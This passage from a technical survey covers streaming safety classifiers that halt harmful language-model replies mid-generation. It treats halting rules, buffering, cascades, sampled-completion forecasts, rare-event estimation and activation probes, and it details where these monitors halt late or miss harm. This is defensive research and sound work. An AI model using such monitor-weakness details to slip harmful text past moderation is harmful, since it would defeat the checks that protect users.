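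The same reasoning works for a reply of any length. Let *t* count sentences, *a* be the cost of a false halt, *d*ₜ₊₁ the cost of the harm in the next sentence, and *V*ₜ the lowest expected cost from this point on. Then

*V*ₜ = min{ *a*(1 − *h*ₜ), E[*d*ₜ₊₁ + *V*ₜ₊₁] }

where E means the average over possible next sentences, and *V* is 0 once the reply is complete. The service should halt when the first term is smaller. Harm already shown doesn't appear in the formula, because no decision can undo it.

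Under the rule, the right decision depends on both the harm probability and how much the next sentence is likely to reveal, so a fixed threshold on that probability can't always be right. Suppose the next sentence would move the forecast from 0.4 to either 0.5 or 0.3. The service would halt in both cases, so reading the sentence would only expose harm.

The decision to halt also depends on how severe the harm would be. If the reply might contain weapon-making instructions, and the loss from showing them in full were 500 instead of 5, the service would halt at a harm probability of 0.1 as well as at 0.9. Waiting could help only if the next sentence might bring that probability below about 0.002.

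Applying the rule exactly would take a lot of sampling. To estimate how far the forecast might move, a service could draw 16 possible next sentences and complete each one 16 times, or 256 completions for one decision. Published systems use simpler rules for when to wait.

### Trials that stop on a predicted result

Medical researchers face a similar choice when a trial's early results already point to its outcome. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols*, from an online statistics text, explains that continuing to the planned end raises an ethical problem, because some patients may get a treatment that researchers could already have known to be inferior. Researchers can test the data at several interim points, but they then have to keep the repeated tests from raising the false positive rate.

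In *Stochastically curtailed tests in long-term clinical trials* (1982), Lan, Simon and Halperin proposed stopping a trial early based on a forecast of its final result. Researchers running a trial choose the final analysis in advance. At each interim point, they calculate the probability that this analysis will reject the null hypothesis, which is usually that the treatment makes no difference. They stop and reject the hypothesis if that probability is high even assuming the hypothesis is true. They stop and accept it if acceptance is likely even assuming the treatment works. A companion paper, *An aid to data monitoring in long-term clinical trials*, recommends using this conditional probability to monitor trials.

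The final analysis corresponds to the judge, and the conditional probability corresponds to the harm probability. The gambler's argument also applies here. If the treatment has no effect and the final test has a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the conditional probability starts at 5 per cent and is a martingale, so it can reach 80 per cent in at most 0.05/0.8, or 6.25 per cent, of such trials. Stopping at that level raises the false-positive rate from 5 to at most 6.25 per cent, however often the researchers look at the data.

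Streaming moderation differs from a clinical trial in three ways. Trial researchers must assume a treatment effect size before they can forecast results, whereas a service that runs the generator can sample continuations from the true distribution. Stopping a trial early is final, whether or not the treatment looks effective, but a streaming service can let a reply continue and still halt it later. Evidence in a trial also tends to build up gradually as patients join, while a single word, such as the "However" in the poaching example, can change the direction of a reply.

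The most useful difference is that a service can generate and read the next sentence without showing it to the user, while researchers can't observe the next patient's outcome without treating the patient. In the numerical example, hiding the sentence reduces the loss from waiting to 0.35, plus any loss from the delay. Waiting is then better than halting unless the loss from the delay is more than a quarter of the loss from a false halt.

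### Counting flags before halting

Li and colleagues' monitor uses a *delay-k* rule, halting a reply once *k* tokens, not necessarily consecutive, have scored above a threshold. As *k* increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They used *k* = 4 for their main results, and suggest a lower value for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

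The monitor learned which tokens to flag by training on the FineHarm data set. To build FineHarm, Li and colleagues took replies from WildGuard, an existing safety data set, and generated additional harmful ones with an uncensored version of Llama 3.1. Three moderation tools labelled the new replies by majority vote. A language model then labelled each sentence, and the researchers marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences.

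They also tried labelling tokens by comparing the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored one gave to each token, and by asking GPT-4o mini to delete words until the text was harmless. A 1.5-billion-parameter monitor had a macro F1 of 97.91 when trained on the word-type labels, compared with 89.92 and 92.76 when trained on the alternatives.

In FineHarm's harmful replies to harmful prompts, 46 per cent of sentences and 33 per cent of words are labelled harmful. If harmful sentences are about as long as the others, roughly 70 per cent of the words in them are labelled harmful. A monitor that reproduced the labels perfectly would then reach its fourth flag about six words into the first harmful sentence. This delay is short, but a password or a chemical's name takes fewer than six words.

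The way FineHarm's benign replies were filtered probably makes reading on look less useful than it is. Li and colleagues kept a benign reply only if the language model had labelled every sentence in it benign, which cut the benign set from 29,564 replies to 16,245. This filter removes safe replies that contain a sentence that looks harmful by itself, as a leaflet on preventing overdoses easily could. Reading on matters most for these replies.

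Tests on other data suggest that the monitor has trouble with such cases. *PGuard* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 97.3 on FineHarm but averages 78.2 across eight sets of replies, one of which is FineHarm. The monitor also flagged 9.06 per cent of benign replies from WildChat, compared with 1.94 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The filtering may not fully explain these results, since any classifier can lose accuracy on unfamiliar data.

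Counting flags over a whole reply also makes long replies more likely to be stopped by mistake. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags one safe token in 1,000 and that its errors are independent. A rule that stops a reply after four flags would stop about 2 per cent of safe replies with 1,000 tokens, but about 73 per cent of those with 5,000. A rule that requires two flags in a row would stop only about 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, respectively. Real errors cluster, so the advantage is smaller in practice, but a rule that uses only recent tokens doesn't accumulate old errors.

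#### Two flags in a row

Qwen3Guard-Stream uses such a rule, flagging a reply only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls this *debouncing*, an engineering term for ignoring brief, spurious signals. In nearly 86 per cent of the 813 replies used in the earlier comparison with StreamGuard, the first flag fell within the first unsafe sentence.

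The rule delays a halt by one token when scores stay high, and by more when they fluctuate. *Run One, Get Two* compares the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream with a classifier that halts at a single high score, on the same 813 replies. The researchers set each threshold so that the classifier flagged at most 5 per cent, or at most 1 per cent, of a separate set of safe replies. The delay in the table is the median number of tokens between the start of the harm and the flag.

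| Classifier | Limit on false alarms | Harmful replies detected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, two flags in a row | 5% | 84.7% | 7 |
| Single high score | 5% | 83.6% | 5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, two flags in a row | 1% | 61.0% | 17 |
| Single high score | 1% | 59.5% | 8.3 |

The researchers say the difference in delay may come partly from the halting rules. The classifiers also differ in design and training, so the comparison can't show how much delay the second flag adds. Training seems to affect the delay more. When the researchers trained a pilot version of the single-score classifier without labels for where harm begins, it detected about as many harmful replies at the 5 per cent limit, but its median delay was 25 tokens. The stricter limit on false alarms reduced detection by about 24 percentage points for both classifiers, far more than an extra flag would.

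A service could require a longer run of flags before halting. *PGuard* measures how long its own flags last, which depends on whether the classifier keeps a memory of earlier tokens. In one type that does, more than 95 per cent of flagged samples had at least 20 tokens in a row scoring above 0.5, and about 93 per cent had at least 50. In versions that judged each position separately, only 60 to 69 per cent had at least 50.

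A service using the type with a memory could therefore require 20 flags in a row before halting and lose few detections, but it would show at least 19 more tokens before each halt. Whether this would prevent many false halts depends on how long false flags last, which the figures don't show because they combine correct and false flags.

#### Checking less often

A service also waits when it checks less often. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026), a paper on probes that take under a millisecond per token, lists check frequency among the settings an operator must choose. When *PGuard* scores only every tenth token, up to nine unscored tokens can appear before the next check. Its probes still update their memory at every token, so a later score reflects the skipped text. In one version, skipping the intermediate scores reduced the slowdown in output from 4.18 to 1.99 per cent.

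### Holding text until it is checked

Yu and colleagues' SentGuard uses the buffer described earlier to read ahead before the user sees the text. The chunks it holds back are often shorter than sentences because it also splits text at commas. An average test reply has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check takes 36 milliseconds.

If the generator paused for every check, the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. SentGuard avoids most of this because its checks overlap with generation. Let *D* be the time per check, *M* the number of chunks and *w* the time to write a chunk. The added delay is then

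(*M* − 1) · max(0, *D* − *w*) + *D*

At 160 tokens per second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write and 36 milliseconds to check, so only the last check delays the reply. At 320 tokens per second, chunks are written slightly faster than they can be checked, and the delay rises from 36 to 102.5 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues calculated these figures by replaying finished replies at assumed speeds, so the figures don't include time spent queuing on a busy server.

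The figures also describe when a reply finishes and leave out the delay before it starts to appear. At 20 tokens per second, the model takes half a second to write the first ten-token chunk, and the user sees nothing until that chunk has passed its check. Without the buffer, the first word would appear almost at once. A user would probably notice the pause at the start more than the 36 milliseconds at the end.

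Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5 per cent of unsafe replies within their first two chunks. It also wrongly flagged an average of 7.41 per cent of safe replies at some point, ranging from 4.49 per cent on WildGuardTest to 15.20 per cent on Safe-RLHF. The detection figure is measured from the start of the reply, not the start of the harm, so a flag raised well before anything harmful appears counts as a successful detection even if the classifier was reacting only to the prompt.

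SentGuard can also return "uncertain", which Yu and colleagues define as a prefix with signs of risk but too little evidence for a confident verdict. Reading on could help here, and they note that a service could keep monitoring the reply. But their streaming tests mainly count "uncertain" as unsafe, which favours early halts. Waiting instead would lower the false-positive rate and delay some correct halts, but the main results don't show the size of either effect.

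A buffer protects the user only if the classifier recognises the harm while the text is still hidden. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a reply ridicules someone through a list of ten kindly worded suggestions. Their classifier halted the reply at token 105 of 236, after four suggestions had appeared. A one-sentence buffer would have hidden at most the last of those four, because the classifier had passed the earlier ones.

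### Asking a slower model

A service can also pause while a slower model checks the text generated so far. The slower model may correct a fast classifier's misreading, but it can't determine what the generator will write next. If the overdose opening really has a 10 per cent probability of leading to harmful output, a perfect second model would also return 10 per cent, and only more text could show whether the output becomes harmful.

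*PGuard* describes an arrangement like the Constitutional Classifiers cascade. The second stage in *PGuard* is a slower model, YuFeng-XGuard, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers tested the arrangement on replies to prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and on benign replies from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

| System | Precision, risky replies | Recall, risky replies | Alpaca replies blocked |
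|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95.00% | 86.36% | 0.215% |
| Slower model alone | 90.48% | 86.36% | 0.144% |
| Probe, then slower model | 100.00% | 86.36% | 0.056% |

As in any cascade, the combination can't have higher recall than the probe. The evidence that it improves precision on risky replies is weak, because the percentages are consistent with a test with as few as 22 harmful replies, of which each system caught 19. In that case, the slower model removed only one false alarm.

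The Alpaca result is more convincing. The 0.056 per cent corresponds to 16 blocked replies, which implies a sample of nearly 29,000. The second check removed about three-quarters of the probe's false alarms. The combination blocked fewer benign replies than either model did alone, so the two models must have made partly different mistakes.

These tests compare verdicts and don't measure the delay. Suppose the slower model takes two seconds and the generator writes 50 tokens per second. If the service keeps showing text during the review, as FreoStream's design allows, the user sees another 100 tokens. If harm is spread evenly across a 400-token reply, those tokens carry a quarter of it, well above the 15 per cent at which waiting stopped being worthwhile in the cost example.

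If the service holds the text instead, only users with flagged replies have to wait. On traffic like Alpaca, a two-second pause for 0.215 per cent of replies averages about 4 milliseconds per reply. Ordinary conversations would be flagged more often. *PGuard*'s probes for two smaller generators flagged between 4.4 and 5.4 per cent of benign WildChat replies, which would raise the average delay to around 100 milliseconds and send more than 20 times as many replies to the slower model.

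## Where filling in completions misleads

Sampled completions give a good estimate of the harm probability only if they resemble what the generator would have written and the judge labels them correctly. If either condition fails, drawing more completions reduces the estimate's variance but not its bias.

### A continuation model too ready to do harm

Suppose the generator gives instructions 10 per cent of the time after the overdose opening, but the operator samples completions from a less cautious model that gives them 60 per cent of the time. With enough samples, the estimated probability of instructions will be close to 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the service will halt every reply that opens this way, even though nine in ten of them would not have given instructions.

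Qwen3Guard's developers had to guard against overestimates when they built training labels for the streaming version of their classifier. They had replies that were labelled "unsafe" or "controversial" as a whole, and they wanted to find the token where the problem began. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Cut the reply after each token, and have a varied group of language models write several continuations of each prefix.
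2. Label every completed reply with the version of Qwen3Guard that reads whole replies.
3. Flag the prefix if at least 85 per cent of its completions are unsafe or controversial. In pilot tests, this threshold agreed well with human labels.
4. Show each flagged prefix to a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and ask whether the text is unsafe as it stands, without predicting what comes next.
5. Place the boundary at the first token where both checks agree. That token and all later ones get the reply's label, and earlier tokens count as safe.

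The developers added the fourth step because sampling can overstate a token's risk. They explain that language models can drift into harmful content from any starting token, so even a harmless token may have mostly unsafe completions.

This could happen because the continuation models are more prone to harm than the generator, which would make the 85 per cent a bad forecast. Alternatively, the user may have asked for something dangerous that the generator is about to supply, in which case the forecast is good even though the prefix is still harmless. The second case is probably common, because the procedure starts from replies that turned out badly. The larger model's veto gives the right boundary label in both cases, but it doesn't correct a bad forecast. Someone training a forecaster couldn't use the resulting labels, because they mark a harmless prefix as safe however likely harm is to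 follow.

For boundary labels, the larger model's veto may contribute more than sampling. If later text can't undo harm, every completion of a harmful prefix is harmful, so sampling should also flag any prefix that the larger model correctly rejects. Sampling then helps only by catching the larger model's mistakes and reducing how much text that model has to process.

#### What sampling measures in mathematics

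Work on mathematical reasoning inspired the developers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models to find the first wrong step in a worked solution. They compared three sources of training labels: human annotators, a language model that read each step, and sampling, which judges a step by whether completions that start from it reach the right answer. The table gives F1 scores for finding the first error, with the average taken over four sets of problems.

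| Source of labels | School arithmetic | Olympiad problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |

Sampling gave the best results on school arithmetic and by far the worst on olympiad problems. This is probably because a model can usually finish an easy problem from a correct step, so failure suggests the step was wrong, whereas on hard problems it often fails even from correct steps. The model trained on sampled labels accepted only 41 per cent of the fully correct olympiad solutions, compared with 97 per cent for the model trained on the judge's labels.

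Zhang and colleagues conclude that sampling measures how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, rather than whether the step itself is correct. Forecasting differs from boundary detection in the same way. They also tried keeping only the solutions where sampling and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This discarded about 60 per cent of the data, and training on the rest worked about as well as using the judge's labels alone.

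#### Correcting with the generator's probabilities

An operator that can look up the generator's probability for each completion can correct the forecast itself. If *p*(*r*) is the generator's probability for a remainder and *q*(*r*) the continuation model's, the corrected estimate is

*ĥ*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σₘ [*p*(*r*⁽ᵐ⁾)/*q*(*r*⁽ᵐ⁾)] · *L*(*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ, *r*⁽ᵐ⁾)

This is *importance sampling*. If the two models differ only at a single token, which decides between advice and instructions, each harmful completion in the example gets a weight of 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. The corrected estimate then averages 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1, which matches the generator's own rate. With 16 completions its standard error is 0.02, compared with 0.075 for sampling from the generator directly, because the harm-prone model produces harmful completions more often.

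Real weights vary more, because each is the product of the probability ratios for all the tokens in the remainder. If the generator's probability is 5 per cent higher at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000, and one such completion can dominate the estimate.

A moderation company that sees only text can't calculate weights, but it can compare its forecasts with how the replies actually end. If replies with a forecast of 0.6 turn harmful 10 per cent of the time, it should treat 0.6 as 0.1.

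### A continuation model that refuses too often

The opposite mismatch makes the service underestimate the risk of harm. If the generator gives instructions 60 per cent of the time and the continuation model only 10 per cent, the service lets all these replies continue past the opening. It may still catch the harmful ones once the instructions begin, so the usual result is a late halt. This mismatch is easy to introduce by mistake because most public chat models are trained to refuse dangerous requests. It may explain why StreamGuard halted fewer replies on time when Qwen alone wrote its completions.

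Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much safety-trained models differ. They gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. The first column of figures shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely token. The second shows the share that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random draws.

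| Model | Most likely reply | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For at least 56 per cent of the requests, Llama 3.1 8B produced a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 draws and Olmo 3 7B never did, although both models look safe when judged on one reply. An operator who used Olmo to complete Llama's partial replies to these requests would find no harm. The experiment started from the prompt alone, so the gap could be larger or smaller when the models continue a partial reply.

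Importance weights also work less well in this direction. In the example, each harmful completion would get a weight of 6, and the standard error with 16 completions would be 0.45, compared with 0.12 when sampling from the generator. In 19 per cent of sets of 16, no completion would be harmful, so the estimate would be zero whatever the weights.

Choosing a continuation model from the same family as the generator may help. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a streaming classifier for one model on another model's replies. For Qwen3-8B, training on replies from Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as training on its own, but replies from Llama 3.1 8B worked notably worse. They suggest that differences in refusal style and tokenization may explain the gap, which narrowed when they trained on replies from a mixture of other models. These results concern training data, not sampled completions,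 but both depend on the same similarity between models.

Medical statisticians call this problem a misspecified imputation model. *Multiple imputation of missing data under missing at random* reports simulations in which imputation gave biased results because the model misspecified the relationships between variables, even though it was compatible with the final analysis. Predictive mean matching, which fills each gap with a real value from a similar case, reduced the problem. A moderation system could similarly borrow labels from the generator's finished replies with similar prefixes. But the service halts replies whose prefixes score above the threshold, so the only finished ones to borrow from are those it has completed in private.

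### Harm too rare to appear in a sample

Even with the right continuation model, sampling can miss a rare outcome. If the harm probability is 1 per cent, a set of 16 completions contains no harmful one 85 per cent of the time, and the estimate is zero. Most of the remaining sets contain exactly one, which gives an estimate of 6.25 per cent. The estimates are right on average, but each is either zero or at least six times too high. It takes about 300 completions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful one. Sixteen safe completions in a row are compatible with a harm probability as high as 17 per cent.

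Often this doesn't matter. A service with a threshold of 0.5 lets the reply continue whether the harm probability is 0 or 1 per cent, and a classifier trained on sampled targets averages the errors over many similar prefixes. Rare outcomes matter when the harm is severe. In the earlier example of weapon-making instructions, the service should halt unless the harm probability is below about 0.2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a prefix is below that level, it would need about 1,500 completions, all safe.

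Learning the average in advance doesn't remove the difficulty. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that a perfect forecaster's score before the first token would already be the probability they want to estimate. Training a forecaster requires examples of the event, and an event with probability *p* occurs only about once in 1/*p* ordinary samples.

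#### Making rare harm common, then reweighting

The harm-prone continuation model is useful here. Angell and colleagues create one deliberately by adding a vector to the target model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They then sample from this altered model and apply importance weights. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they can mix the two models' probabilities at each token, or generate only the first part of the reply with the altered model and the rest with the original.

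They report that this takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Without the weighting, 500 samples would contain no such event 95 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of even rarer events, down to one in a billion. They adjust the model's weights to make the event more likely, while limiting how far the altered model departs from the original. For events below 1 in 10 million, 128 samples from an altered GPT-2 gave estimates that were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value in 95 per cent of runs. The 128 samples don't include the work of training the altered model. The researchers tested events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the presence of particular tokens, rather than harmful replies.

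Both methods work for any fixed input, so an operator could apply them to a prompt and prefix. But they need preparation and access to the generator's internals, so they suit audits better than live decisions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes its estimator as diagnostic rather than defensive, and that description fits these two methods as well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest probabilities of bad behaviour seen in a small test to predict what will appear across up to 1,000 times as many queries. An operator could use this to estimate how much rare harm its classifier will face, but not to decide which reply to stop.

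A rate of harm measured for one prefix may also be badly wrong for another that means nearly the same thing. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request, with no attempt to deceive the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

The judge's mistakes can also distort estimates of rare harms. Suppose the true harm probability is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000. The estimate then approaches 11 in 10,000, eleven times the true rate, and nearly all the flagged completions are safe. The table above could have the same problem. If the model never produced a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, the table would still show at least one "harmful" answer for 63 per cent of requests. The real error rate was probably lower, at least on Olmo's replies, because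 Olmo's figure was only 17.9 per cent. For very rare harms, people should check the flagged completions before anyone relies on the estimate.

### Text that the generator doesn't write

Many assistants now pause in the middle of a task to search the web, run a program or ask the user a question. What comes back becomes part of the context for everything the generator writes next. The generator's probabilities cover its own words but not these. Writing *z* for the outside text, the harm probability is

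*h*ₜ = Σ_z *P*(*z* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ) · *h*(*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ, *z*)

Sampling from the generator can estimate the second factor for any given *z*, but the first depends on the web, the program or the person.

Suppose an assistant answering a question about a medicine is about to run a search. If the search returns a health service's page, the chance of a harmful reply is 1 per cent. If it returns a forum post with dangerous instructions, the chance is 60 per cent. If 5 per cent of searches return such a post, the overall chance of a harmful reply is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 4 per cent. A continuation model that makes up the search result will probably write a typical page, so its estimate will be close to 1 per cent. The estimate could also be too high, if the model invents a dangerous page that the real search engine would have filtered out.

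The work on rare events does not cover this source of risk. Yang and colleagues are concerned with agents that might delete a production database, but they estimate only the risk from the model's random sampling on a fixed input.

Waiting for a search result usually works better than guessing it. The result arrives before the generator writes anything about it, so the service can stop sampling at the tool call, let the search run, and sample again with the real result in the context. This is safe for actions that only read information. If the next action sends a message or deletes a file, the service has to check it before it runs, and the text of the proposed action is usually the best evidence. The service can apply boundary detection to the action by judging whether it is acceptable as it stands.

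A user's next message is harder to fill in, because the service can't obtain it without showing the reply. The message matters only if the judge labels whole conversations. In that case, the operator can simulate several plausible kinds of user and report the harm probability for each, as in a sensitivity analysis. Averaging these into a single probability would require guessing how common each kind of user is.

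### Harm the judge can't see

A judge that reads only the finished reply can miss harm that depends on the prompt or is spread over several replies. When it does, it labels every sampled completion "safe", and the estimate of harm is zero. Because the labels all agree, the estimate looks certain, which makes this error more misleading than a noisy estimate.

The useful information is in the prompt and the earlier conversation, not in the rest of the reply, so better imputation can't help. The service usually has that context already, and the remedy is to show it to the judge and define harm for the conversation as a whole. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, a classifier that read the prompt and reply together had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attack query as separate classifiers did, although the counts were small.

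If the completions' labels were also used to train the classifier, it will have learned to miss the same cases as the judge. An operator should therefore retrain the classifier after changing the judge's input, because using a better judge only for the audit would reveal the misses without correcting them.

### Streaming classifiers that sample nothing

Some recent systems avoid continuation models entirely and look for signs of harm in a model's internal activations.

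NExT-Guard, released in March 2026, turns a whole-reply classifier into a streaming one without training on token labels. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, ran safe and unsafe examples through the whole-reply version of Qwen3Guard and recorded the highest value that each feature reached in each example. They then scored feature *j* by

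*s*ⱼ = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples)/(sum of the two standard deviations)

The system keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. At each token it multiplies each feature's current value by *s*ⱼ, adds up the results and halts the reply if the total passes a threshold.

NExT-Guard had the highest average F1 of the streaming classifiers tested, but the lead depends on one data set.

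| Classifier | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |

Without SafeRLHF, NExT-Guard would be slightly behind. No other classifier in the comparison scored above 64 on SafeRLHF, which suggests that SafeRLHF's labels follow a different standard of harm. Fang and colleagues chose their features using examples from public benchmarks, so the features may simply fit that standard better.

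Fang and colleagues also examined when monitors halted, using 300 replies in which the harm was easy to locate and people had marked the first unsafe token. NExT-Guard's halts were distributed through the replies much like the marked tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor trained on FineHarm tended to halt earlier. Fang and colleagues call these early halts premature and attribute them to overreacting to keywords. That may be right, but all 300 replies contained harm, so an early halt could also be a correct forecast. To distinguish the two, the test would need safe replies with the same openings.

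#### Reading the generator's own activations

Kelp, from October 2025, attaches to the generator and reads its activations as it generates text. It updates a small memory at every token, so evidence of risk can build up over a reply. It has 20 million trainable parameters and adds about 0.4 milliseconds per token, which raised the time for 1,024 tokens from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds.

Kelp learns from whole-reply labels. Its loss pushes the score towards "safe" on the first ten tokens of every reply and towards the reply's label on the last ten. In between, it penalises changes in the score, with an extra penalty for falls. On the WildGuard data, this loss raised streaming F1 from 0.51 to 0.83. It also makes the score more like a boundary verdict than a forecast, because it pushes every opening towards "safe" and penalises falls even when a reply takes a safer turn.

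Li, Wu and colleagues describe a step that anticipates rising risk by extending the latest change in Kelp's memory. But in use, the step extends that change by only 1/2,048, so it can hardly predict anything. Any predictive ability has to come from the generator's activations, which may carry information about what the generator is likely to write.

When Kelp replaced flagged replies with refusals, the share of harmful replies fell from 16.5 to 2.0 per cent. The 2.0 per cent figure includes replaced replies as safe, so it leaves out any harmful text that a streaming user would have seen before the flag.

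Kelp's training data came from the model it was protecting, so there was no mismatch between models. In effect, each training prefix had one real completion. However, Kelp needs access to the generator's internals and works best after retraining for each new generator. NExT-Guard needs no access to the generator, but its features come from a classifier, and it can't learn how often a particular generator continues safely after a dangerous opening. Both systems also inherit the gaps in the labels they were built on.

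### Testing whether completions add information

Completions show what the generator tends to do from a given point, which is useful only if the classifier doesn't already know it.

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.2 to two equally common kinds of opening that look alike, but one kind turns harmful 2 per cent of the time and the other 38 per cent. If we sampled sixteen completions of each opening, we would find at least three harmful ones for 97 per cent of the riskier openings and for fewer than 1 per cent of the others, so sampling would separate the two kinds well. If both kinds turned harmful 20 per cent of the time, sampling would only add noise to the classifier's score.

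An operator can measure how much extra information improves predictions of a reply's final label. It takes replies that finished without interruption, cuts them at random points, and predicts each label first from the prefix alone and then with one addition, such as the share of harmful completions, the earlier conversation or the next real sentence. The benefit of each addition is the reduction in average cross-entropy loss on replies not used for training. The table continues the example, assuming that the next sentence would move the harm probability to either 5 or 95 per cent.

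| Information used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Prefix alone | 0.50 |
| Prefix and enough completions to separate the two kinds | 0.38 |
| Prefix and the next sentence | 0.20 |

With these made-up numbers, reading one more sentence is worth much more than sampling and takes less computation. The service should hold that sentence back while checking it, if it can. Sampling is more attractive when users see text immediately, or when the next sentence alone could contain all the harm. StreamGuard's published experiments don't include such a comparison.

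The test replies should come from the generator in use, running with its real tools, and the judge should see the full context. Otherwise a continuation model could appear to help only because it shares the test's mistakes. The operator should also check the results at the threshold it plans to use, since a low average loss can hide poor forecasts of rare, severe harm.

Boundary detection is enough when a forecast wouldn't change the decision. If the prefix is already harmful and more harm could follow, the service should halt. If the prefix is harmless and a buffer will catch the next sentence, the service can continue. CARE further reduces the need for a forecast by deleting flagged text and having the generator try again, so a false alarm usually delays a reply rather than blocking it. Qwen3Guard's developers tested CARE with their streaming classifier, a 40-token buffer and up to five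 retries. On prompts designed to provoke harm, the share of safe replies from a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

Analysing only the complete records is sometimes better than imputing the missing values, as Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019) show in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*. *Recovery of information from multiple imputation* found that imputation helps much less when the main variable of interest is the one with gaps, and that it can add bias if the imputation model fits badly. A halted reply is a similar case, because its missing label is what the service wants to know. The same study recommends running the simpler analysis alongside the imputation and investigating any large difference. A moderation service can likewise run a boundary detector alongside its forecaster and privately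 finish more of the replies on which the two disagree.
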